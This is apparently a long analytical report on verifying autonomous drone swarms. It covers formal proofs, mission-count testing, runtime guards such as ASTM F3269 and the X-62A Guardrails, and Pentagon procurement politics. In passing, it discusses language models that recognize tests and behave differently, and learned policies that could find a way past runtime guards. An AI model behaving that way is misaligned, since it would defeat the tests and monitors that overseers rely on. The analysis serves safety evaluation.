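Jamming makes verification harder, whatever the network's size. Drones that can't receive one another's messages need a policy with memory, so a verifier has to cover what a drone might have in memory as well as what it might observe. Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory, teams of policies and transformers among the main open problems. They also ask when checking each drone separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety. It isn't always enough. A rule that allows each drone to leave its strip in an emergency may be safe for one drone but leave the whole area unsearched if all five use it.

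Researchers have begun to verify such policies probabilistically instead of with certainty. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach partly because exact methods scale poorly, and tests it on policies with memory for two simulated agents that must push a box together.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied a system closer to a drone group. They trained neural networks to control three, five or seven simulated drones, which exchanged learned messages while searching for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. They then trained a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate each network. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time. A model checker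 calculated a 0.3 percent chance of a collision during a 200-step mission, below the limit of 1 percent. All five safety properties passed, but two of the 13 others failed, including a requirement that the drones find all three targets in at least half of their missions.

The proof is about the trees, though, and the drones would fly with the networks. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case formula for the difference. If the tree and the network disagree on a fraction *ε* of decisions and a mission has *H* steps, then

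network's collision risk ≤ tree's collision risk + *H* × *ε*.

With *H* = 200 and *ε* = 0.021, the limit is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 420 percent. No probability can exceed 100 percent, so this limit rules nothing out, as they acknowledge. To guarantee a risk below 1 percent, the tree would have to match the network in about 99.9965 percent of decisions. They therefore ran the networks through 10,000 simulated missions and measured a collision rate of 0.2 percent, which is reassuring but is a test result rather than a guarantee.

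In their group calculation, they could check three drones jointly, but for larger teams they checked pairs, estimated how the other drones would behave and added up the risks. The calculation for seven drones took 3 hours and 46 minutes. They put the worst-case error from these estimates at 1.68 percentage points, which alone exceeds the 1 percent limit, so their claim that the total would stay well below the limit can't be right. The errors were probably much smaller in practice, because simulation gave nearly the same collision rate as the calculation.

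The results also assume that the drones start at random places across the grid. Farooq and Iqbal warn that drones starting in a cluster could behave differently, and a military group launched from one truck would start in a cluster.

### Who checks the specification?

Nobody can yet prove much about what a language model will do, but an ordinary model checker can examine a plan it has written. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, built such a system for farm robots. It handles an order in these steps:

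1. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 turns the order into a plan.
2. A second copy, which does not receive the plan, turns the same order into a temporal-logic specification.
3. A program generates example missions that would satisfy the specification, and a different model, GPT-5, decides whether they match the order.
4. A model checker tests whether the plan satisfies the specification.
5. If anything fails, the system sends the error back and the models try again.

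The tests covered 14 orders, each tried five times. Eleven orders succeeded every time, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded overall. The system detected 16 conflicts between its parts and resolved 10 by itself. Some came from ambiguous language, such as an order for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings or four. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and the second copy of Claude produced a better one.

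However, one faulty plan passed every check. A farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the system approved a plan that would have taken the robot off the farmer's land. The results appear to list this same order as five successes out of five. The model checker correctly found that the plan satisfied the specification, but the specification contained the same mistake as the farmer's request.

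If copies of the same model write the plan and the specification, the proof shows only that the two agree. Suppose a commander orders drones to "find the transmitter", and both copies take this to mean the strongest one, which is a jammer the commander didn't mean. The plan sends the drones to the jammer, the specification requires them to go there, and the checker correctly reports that the plan meets the specification. Using a different model as judge reduces the risk of a shared misreading, but that model has to interpret the same ambiguous order.

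The logic in this study also cannot express a limit that applies indefinitely, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin excluded the operator "always" so that a mission of limited length could satisfy every specification. An engineer can still write "do not cross the line until the mission is over", but nothing obliges the model to include such a limit. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that some limits should apply to every mission, whatever the order says.

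It would make sense for people to write those limits once, in advance, and let the model write only the mission-specific part. The commander, rather than GPT-5, could then review the example missions in step 3, an option the system already offers. A commander who saw a simulated drone head for the jammer could object without knowing any formal logic.

This approach suits planners that finish the plan before takeoff. A planner that keeps revising the plan in flight would need a new check after each revision. The check might take only seconds, but no one could approve the new specification while the link was down.

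### Thirty thousand missions

When engineers can't prove a property, they can test it. Suppose a group fails in a fraction *p* of its missions, independently each time. The chance of *n* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5 percent, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

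| To show a failure rate below | Missions without a failure | Flying time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1.5 million hours |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the group would have to fly 30,000 half-hour missions without a failure, which would take 625 days of continuous flight. If it failed once, the required total would rise to about 47,400 missions. A simulator makes this many missions practical, since 1,000 copies running at normal speed would finish 30,000 in 15 hours. But the result would then apply to the simulated group, and errors in the simulator may make its failure rate differ from that of the real one.

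The formula also assumes that the software stays the same. If engineers retrain a policy after 20,000 successful missions, they can't count those missions for the new policy, even though they may reasonably believe that it resembles the old one. Changing a behavior tree creates the same problem in principle, but an engineer can see which branch changed and repeat the tests that involve it.

Test missions also have to resemble real ones, and an enemy has reason to create conditions the tests didn't cover. Suppose a group fails once in 10,000 ordinary missions, but a new enemy jammer makes it fail one time in ten. If the jammer appears in a fifth of all missions, the overall failure rate rises to at least 2 percent, about 200 times the rate measured in testing. An enemy that learned about the weakness would use the jammer more often. Average performance matters less in war than performance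 in the situations an opponent would choose, so some testing time is better used to search for failures than to add to the count of successes.

If a language model recognizes tests, as newer ones often do, thirty thousand good missions would show only how it behaves when it identifies a mission as a test, and more missions of the same kind wouldn't help. Engineers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real operations, which is hard when its prompt includes coordinates and the state of the radio link.

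Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. If the scoring program accepts the position of any transmitter, a drone group that always finds the jammer will pass all 30,000 missions.

### Guards that take over

When aircraft engineers can't fully verify a complicated program, they can leave it in charge and add a simple one that takes over when the aircraft is about to break a stated limit. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the technical standards organization ASTM, sets out how to build such a safeguard for uncrewed aircraft. One of its worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning.

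Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the design in *ASTM F3269*, written while the current edition of the standard was in preparation. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, and if it detects a problem, a switch disconnects the complex program and connects a recovery function, such as a turn away from the line. The paper stresses that the guard keeps the whole aircraft within limits whatever the complex program does, but does not certify that program. The guard therefore has to be as reliable as the complex program would have needed to be.

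Evidence about the guard remains valid when engineers retrain the policy, because the guard hasn't changed. This is a practical advantage over testing. ASTM says the current edition allows upgrades to the complex program after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit. A drone banking at 45 degrees with a speed of 15 meters per second turns in a circle with a radius of

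15<sup>2</sup> / (9.81 × tan 45°) ≈ 23 meters.

If the guard needs a second to react, the drone covers another 15 meters, so the turn must begin at least 38 meters before the line. If the enemy jams GPS and the drone's estimate of its position may be off by 200 meters, the guard must turn the drone back 238 meters before the line, or the drone may cross it.

Nagarajan and colleagues require a working monitor and a working recovery function wherever the complex program is allowed to operate. Where either is missing, engineers must add it or forbid the operation. It is sensible to keep a civil drone away from places with no reliable position signal, but those may be the places a military commander most wants a drone group to search.

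### A guard on a fighter jet

Guards can work in demanding flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one called Guardrails on the X-62A, the modified F-16, in September 2024. Its recovery maneuver is a level half-circle turn. The guard repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately, and calculates a safety margin:

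margin = min{*h*<sub>b</sub>(end of the turn), lowest *h* at any time during the turn}.

Here *h* is positive while the aircraft is inside its limits, and *h*<sub>b</sub> is positive once it has completed the turn. A positive margin means the aircraft still has a safe way out. As the margin shrinks, the guard mixes more of the turn into the pilot's commands instead of taking over suddenly.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside its geofence, the permitted area of airspace, and between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g because the guard limited the command and the aircraft's response overshot it. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, and the overshoots show that the real aircraft differs from that model.

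By the arithmetic above, fourteen successes in randomly sampled flights would show only that the failure rate was below about 19 percent. These tests were harder than random flights because the pilot was trying to make the guard fail. They are also relevant to misaligned controllers, since the guard turned the jet away without any information about why the pilot was heading for the boundary. Nobody has shown that the guard would do as well against a policy that had been trained against it a million times in simulation and might have found a way past it.

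### Limits and intentions

Defense companies already advertise guards for autonomous systems. Shield AI's *Hivemind Solutions* says that parts built to the F3269 standard monitor its autonomous software in real time. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a layer of fixed rules that checks every proposed action against geofences, rules of engagement and human authorization before the drones carry it out. Neither company account includes test results.

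Some rules on BAE Systems' list are much easier for a program to check than others. Checking a geofence requires the drone's position, and checking human authorization requires a valid code from the commander. But a rule of engagement might forbid attacks on civilian vehicles, and checking that requires identifying which vehicles are civilian. If a neural network identifies them, the guard is only as reliable as the network. Under F3269, a guard may not use such unverified information directly, so engineers would first need an independent way to check it. For many rules of engagement, no such check is available on board, and the safest solution is to require a person's approval for each strike.

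A guard also can't enforce a limit that nobody stated. The flight to the jammer broke neither limit in the order, so a guard would not have intervened. Engineers could add a rule against circling jammers after the first such flight, but the drones might then choose another wrong target, such as a radio mast. Even a stated limit can fail to serve its purpose. In the gale described earlier, a guard that enforced the 20 percent battery rule perfectly would still let the drones come down halfway home.

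A guard that only enforces limits, without checking whether the drone is pursuing the right goal, may be enough to prevent serious harm in an unarmed search, where the worst result is a wasted flight and a false report. It offers less protection when drones are armed, because a strike on the wrong truck can satisfy every geographic limit if the truck is inside an area where the commander has permitted attacks.

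Guards on individual drones may also miss failures of the group as a whole. Each drone can stay within its own limits while all five leave strip 4 unsearched. A guard for the whole group would need messages from every drone, so it would be vulnerable to the same jamming as the mission layer.

### Is proof getting cheaper?

Formally verified software is rare. One main reason, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), is that experts have had to write the proofs by hand.

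AI is removing much of that work. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that language models now translate ordinary statements into formal ones and find proofs at scale, while checking a finished proof still takes little computation. A model's invalid proofs do no harm, because a small, trusted program rejects them. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports on a large project in which AI wrote software and designs under constant machine checking. Its developers, assessing their own system, recorded the costs and concluded that at AI speed, verification is essential to productivity rather than an extra expense.

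For drones, automatic verification should help most with the parts that people or models write as ordinary code, such as behavior trees, auctions and guards. But *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* notes that the usual tests of AI provers leave out programs whose parts run at the same time and share changing data, as the parts of a drone group do.

Using AI to write proofs helps less with large neural networks than with guards. Proving something about a guard mostly takes a person's time, and AI can do that work instead. Proving something about a large network is hard mainly because existing tools have to examine so many cases. AI might find better methods, but writing today's proofs faster won't make it feasible to verify a planner with billions of parameters.

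The trusted program also cannot check whether the engineer asked for the right thing. It rejects a wrong proof but accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* says that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. As proofs take less work, engineers should put more of their effort into choosing the statements to prove, with help from the people who will command the drones.

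### The designs compared

| Design | Proof | Testing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior tree | Many stated properties of one drone, often in seconds or minutes; groups need simplified models | Useful for finding what the model left out; an engineer can see which tests to repeat after a change | A guard can hold position, altitude and battery limits, and is usually simple enough to prove as well |
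| Small learned policy | Exact if it has few possible inputs; otherwise mostly single decisions | The main evidence for a whole mission; starts again after retraining | The same limits as for a tree, and more necessary because the policy is harder to read |
| Team of learned policies | Approximate results for a few simulated drones | Expensive, because drones, enemies and radio failures combine in so many ways | Limits on each drone; limits on the group only while messages get through |
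| Language model as translator or plan author | Nothing useful about the model, but a checker can examine its finished plan | Can measure how often it misreads typical orders | A person or program can reject the plan before takeoff, and guards work as usual in flight |
| Standing language-model planner | Nothing useful about the model; each revised plan needs a new check | Weak evidence if the model can recognize tests | Guards, a short list of permitted functions and human approval of strikes; none of these reveals a wrong goal within the limits |

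## Whether competition favors the less verifiable designs

No army sets out to buy software that engineers can't check. It could still end up with such software if each buyer, in a hurry, picked whatever performed best. The argument that military competition works this way has four premises:

1. Learned policies and language models do better than scripts on the things a buyer can see.
2. A buyer sees good performance sooner than rare failures.
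3. Fear of a rival leads armies to shorten testing.
4. No other force offsets these pressures.

The first two premises explain why an army in a hurry would choose a neural network over a behavior tree. The third premise alone does not, because such an army might field a behavior tree with a faulty battery branch as readily as a neural network with a wrong target.

### A race in which caution costs speed

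*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the third premise as a game in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precaution slows a team by an equal amount. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

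Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own to just under *s* − *Δ*. It would then get about *s* − *Δ*, whereas it gets *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. It stays behind as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, which means *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can take only a fifth of the possible precautions and causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to 60 percent, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be as careful as it likes.

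Large differences in skill also reduce the danger. At full enmity, the average chance of disaster for two teams is 67 percent when capabilities range from 0 to 1, but 23 percent when they range from 0 to 4, because the leader is then usually too far ahead for a reckless rival to catch. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can knowing exactly how close rivals are, because teams with that information take more risks than teams without it.

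Several of these assumptions fit drones badly. Armies replace their software again and again, so there is no single winner. A drone that attacks the wrong people usually harms the army that launched it or civilians nearby, and that army's enemy may benefit. The model also treats precaution as a single number, so it can explain why armies would test less but not why they would prefer neural networks.

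Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, makes an argument that fits weapons better. In *Killer Apps* (2019) and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he doubts that countries are in a true AI arms race but warns that believing in one could lead each of them to test less thoroughly. This could happen even if no country wins anything, as long as commanders believe that a delay would hurt them more than a defect. If Scharre is right, the effects should appear in deadlines, testing staff and rules, all of which leave public evidence.

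### What learned parts visibly do better

Jamming gives Ukraine and Russia a strong reason to put learned software on their drones. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, most drones fall or drift off course when they lose the link to their operator. Carrying out a single strike with a first-person-view drone can also occupy three to six people. In an earlier study, from March 2025, Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. At those rates a unit needs fewer than two drones per hit, on average, instead of five to ten.

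But the software behind this gain sits below the mission layer. It recognizes a target, which a person has usually already chosen, and steers toward it. The CSIS analysis describes such narrow functions as routine in Ukraine and attributes much of the country's advantage to Delta, its battle management software. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It gradually added tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, stream video and send secure messages. Delta is valuable because it connects the roughly 400 types of drone that Ukraine fields. AI analyzes some of the video, but connecting so many incompatible machines is mainly a job for ordinary software.

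The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge required systems to take orders in plain speech, and no scripted system competes with language models at that. Language models and learned policies have not yet been shown to choose a group's next action better than scripts do. The published comparisons mostly used weak scripts, and the tuned behavior tree of Giacomossi and colleagues came within about 3 percent of the most its drones could have achieved.

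The first premise is therefore true of seeing and understanding speech, but doubtful for the choice that matters most here. A well-informed buyer could combine a learned target recognizer with a scripted mission layer, but a buyer who has only watched the whole system succeed in a demonstration may not know which part made it succeed.

### Two hundred missions or thirty thousand

If one supplier's drones complete 90 percent of their missions and another's complete 80 percent, a buyer can usually tell which is better after about 200 missions with each. To show that the better one attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 missions, the buyer needs about 30,000 missions without such an attack, or about 150 times as many.

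The U.S. Air Force's competition for drone-wingman software fits this pattern. In June 2026 the Air Force picked three of its six suppliers for the first paid phase because they could meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, that schedule and cost also counted in the choice of aircraft makers. The Air Force awarded the aircraft contracts four months early. It plans to buy more than 150 of the jets by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. If 1,000 jets each flew 100 missions a year with the same software, a fault that appears once in 10,000 missions would appear ten times a year.

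The payment terms provide some protection, because operators' feedback affects the fee and the Air Force can license a rival's software at any time over the next six years. Pilots will soon complain about a wingman that wanders off or ignores instructions. But they are unlikely to encounter a one-in-10,000 fault during two six-month phases, and switching suppliers restarts the count of safe missions.

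None of this shows that learned software won. The U.S. Air Force has not disclosed whether the programs from Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI use scripts, learned policies or a mixture. Shield AI's Gutierrez has mentioned both scripted and learned components in Hivemind.

Scripts have rare faults too, but a model checker can often find them before a flight, so the second premise counts mainly against large networks. In *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, someone familiar with talks between the Pentagon and AI companies asked Axios whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behavior could be too catastrophic to accept. If each mission carried that chance, the risk of at least one occurrence in 100,000 missions would be about 10 percent.

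### Deadlines and the people who check

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to provide the most advanced models "without delay". It justifies this partly by saying that rivals deploy autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. But it also requires testing and verification, and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

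Its definitions are stricter than the slogans suggest. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which comes close to ruling out misaligned goals. Nobody can yet prove that a language model is steerable in this sense. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a commander can't do when the radio link is jammed. Taken literally, the two definitions would rule out a standing language-model planner on any mission that might lose its radio link.

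Officials are unlikely to read them that way. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its rules on autonomous weapons but gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, so the new rules were due a month before the methods for checking compliance.

The Pentagon has also reorganized itself to buy drones faster. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to put both procurement and combat under one four-star officer. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

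*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the dates from a November 30 memo that Vincent obtained. The department must consult Congress on the command's buying powers by December 31, propose a commander by January 7, 2027, and begin operations by October 1. If Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and at scale, and the quoted text doesn't mention testing.

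Fast adaptation limits the evidence about each software version. If a unit flies 500 missions between updates and all of them go well, they show only that the version's failure rate was below about 0.6 percent, and then engineers replace it. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth has also suggested testing weapons on battlefields where feasible. Battlefields have real jammers and a real enemy, which no test range can fully copy, but the failures that testing is supposed to find will hurt people there. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Turse that the command's purpose was to cut out oversight that autonomous systems badly need.

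Meanwhile, in a May 2025 memo, Hegseth cut the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons, by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. A separate office, which is meant to oversee responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials also acknowledged to Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, that AI projects don't always follow the Pentagon's own guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects that the watchdog surveyed included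 weapons that recognize targets.

This is strong evidence of haste and thin oversight, but weaker evidence that anyone has shortened the testing of a particular drone group, because the services do much of that testing themselves and publish little about it. Some advocates of speed also do not want less testing. The CSIS analysis argues that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every engagement, but it proposes that the United States catch up through its own exercises, with systematic study of where autonomous systems fail.

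### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main formal check on hasty fielding. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Both need rigorous verification and realistic tests against an adaptive enemy. They must also stay within the time and area their commander intended, and stop or ask for instructions if they can't. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

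Two of these rules should favor scripts. One requires the technology to be transparent to the relevant staff, who must also be able to audit and explain it. The other requires officials to repeat the senior review if a weapon's algorithms change so much that the weapon no longer matches what they approved. Retraining a policy could trigger a new review, whereas adding a branch to a tree probably wouldn't.

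However, the directive has gaps at the mission layer. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so the six drones that search for a radar would be exempt, even if another unit fired a missile at the position they reported. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing but no senior review. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), some weapons that could act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy forbids units to use them that way. The CSIS analysis adds that officials still apply the definition to the drone or missile, although the software that commands it may soon select the targets. It recommends that the directive cover that software explicitly.

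In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets up a procedure for approving weapons that need no further human action once someone has activated them.

The 90 days for revising the directive ended on September 3. Tan described the revision as pending in July, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. Outsiders can't judge from how the directive is applied either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refused to comment on whether any particular weapon had gone through the review.

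### Who decides that a model is reliable enough?

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered companies selling AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though only the second ban is relevant to drone groups.

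The Pentagon's case is that authority over military uses belongs to an elected government, which answers for its wars in a way that a software company doesn't. Officials told Axios that the military could not litigate individual uses with a supplier before or after the fact. A company that can refuse a use might also switch off a tool that soldiers depend on, and the White House order now requires agencies to make sure that no supplier can do that. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible for lawful use. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, so the Pentagon can argue that its own legal reviews would exclude a hopelessly unreliable weapon.

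In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to defending democracies, said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making models more reliable. Anthropic's warning is more credible because a developer has seen more of its model's failures than any customer, and because the company had a contract to lose.

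The "lawful" standard sets no maximum failure rate, so a weapon could pass a legal review and still attack the wrong vehicle too often for any sensible commander to accept. Anthropic banned a kind of use without naming a failure rate at which it would lift the ban. One source told Axios they doubted that the company could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to know how the military used Claude, but another said it could. The two sides' cases are compatible, since the Pentagon may be the right body to decide even if Anthropic is right that the technology is not yet reliable enough.

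The Pentagon threatened to cut Anthropic off and label it a supply chain risk. In February and March it took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Other suppliers will have noticed what can happen to a company that refuses the Pentagon.

AI companies also made different choices about the Orchestrator challenge. Bloomberg reported in February that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered. OpenAI took a limited part. According to Axios, its models would translate voice commands into digital instructions but would not control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. Axios described xAI as the only leading AI lab to bid, but Bloomberg later reported that Google had entered and then withdrawn, and that Anthropic had submitted an unsuccessful proposal to use Claude to turn a commander's intent into instructions, without autonomous targeting.

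These choices affected who would build the software more than whether it would be built, since the program advanced without Google and Anthropic. An army can also use a model with public parameters, which no supplier can withdraw. OpenAI's limit may matter more than a refusal would, because it keeps the language model in the role of translator, and people can read its commands before launch. However, the limit covers only OpenAI's part of the system, and another company's software could still replan the mission in flight.

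### Forces on the other side

Commanders have restricted automation that endangered their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that after the first accident Patriot crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby. The second accident happened after a crew brought its launchers back to ready because it believed a missile was coming. The case supports both sides of the argument, because the users did restrict the weapon, but only after it had killed people, and the restriction did not hold when a crew perceived a threat.

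In the race model, the leader's risk depends heavily on who suffers from an accident. Suppose enmity is still full and the lead is still 0.2, but when the winner's system fails, only the winner suffers and the rival gains as much as if it had won safely itself. If the leader takes precautions of *s*, the rival gets 1 − *s* by staying behind, and overtakes only if *s* − 0.2 is greater than 1 − *s*. The leader can therefore take precautions of 0.6 instead of 0.2, which cuts its risk from 80 percent to 40 percent. An army whose drones might attack its own troops is closer to this version than to the original.

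Civilians and host countries also bear some of the harm, though, and it affects a commander only through politics. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) tried to make that connection in a letter to Hegseth, warning that an accident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces, and that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the committee's approval alone doesn't make them law.

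Small drones also lack the computing power for a large language model. Hegseth's new command is supposed to win "the cost exchange" by destroying expensive targets with cheap machines, so it has a reason to keep onboard computers small. This limit hinders only one of the hard-to-verify designs, the language-model planner. The learned flight controller of Chiu and colleagues ran on a tiny processor, and a small learned mission policy might too. Engineers can also run the language model on a ground vehicle, as in Fury, and send its decisions to the drones by radio. If the radio is jammed, the drones lose the planner and need something simpler on board, which could be a script.

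Scripts are also easy to change. A unit that meets a new jammer could add a branch to a behavior tree the same day, but to retrain a policy, someone must first build the jammer into a simulator. If the fastest side to adapt wins, this favors scripts. Language models add to the advantage because they can write the trees. Competition may thus favor using language models to write plans that people and programs can check once they are finished.

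Engineers can also confine a learned part, for example by limiting it to one node of a behavior tree or placing it behind a runtime guard. In the race model, this reduces the speed lost to precaution. If each unit of precaution reduces speed by only half a unit, the leader can take twice as much precaution, 0.4 instead of 0.2 in the original example. Making guards easier to prove correct has the same effect. But guards that sacrifice little speed could also make buyers more willing to accept a planner whose goals nobody has checked.

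The fourth premise, taken literally, is false because offsetting forces exist, and some of them, such as cost and computing power, don't depend on anyone's good judgment. A weaker claim remains, which is that these forces work better against failures that are frequent or that hurt the user than against rare failures that hurt others. A misaligned goal that appears only when the radio link fails would be a rare failure.

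### Demonstrations, contracts and fielded systems

The record looks different depending on how far a system has come:

| System | Stage by late 2026 | What chooses the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Fury | Demonstration | A standing language-model planner |
| DARPA's AI-controlled F-16 | Test flight of one aircraft | An AI agent; DARPA has not named its developers |
| Orchestrator challenge | Prize contest, no public results | Probably language models in different roles |
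| Drone-wingman software | Contracts, no primary supplier yet | Undisclosed |
| AVACORE | Product on sale | Behavior trees, with optional AI plug-ins |
| Swarmer's software in Ukraine | In combat | Unclear from public accounts; a human confirms the target |
| Russia's V2U drone | In combat | Reportedly autonomous; design not public |

Demonstrations have clearly shifted toward learned policies and language models. DARPA's CODE and the Air Force's Golden Horde showed groups following plans and plays around 2019 and 2020, while the most prominent recent demonstrations feature AI pilots and spoken orders. But demonstrations favor new technology, and companies choose which ones to publicize.

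Contracts have shifted toward speed and volume. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started with $225 million in late 2025, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much, according to CSIS. But that money can buy drones that run scripted software as easily as drones that run neural networks. The drone-wingman awards would be the best test of which designs competition favors, because several suppliers offer software for the same aircraft, but the public can't tell which designs they use. If the Air Force disclosed this when it picks a primary supplier in 2027, the disclosure would be better evidence than another year of demonstrations.

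There is evidence that fielded systems use learned software to recognize targets and navigate under jamming, but not that learned policies or language models have taken over the mission layer. In the publicly described Ukrainian systems, a person remains in charge of the target, and Delta helps people coordinate drones but does not replace their decisions.

Russia is the hardest case for this conclusion. The CSIS analysis first says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's "fully autonomous" V2U coming closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means less than doing everything from route planning to the choice of attack. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U carries a small computer built around an Nvidia module. That is enough to run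 an image-recognition network, but it doesn't show what chooses the drone's next action. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had reportedly learned what to attack and flew beyond their operators' control. Their use shows that an army at war accepted learned target selection without a human check, even if the rest of the mission followed a script.
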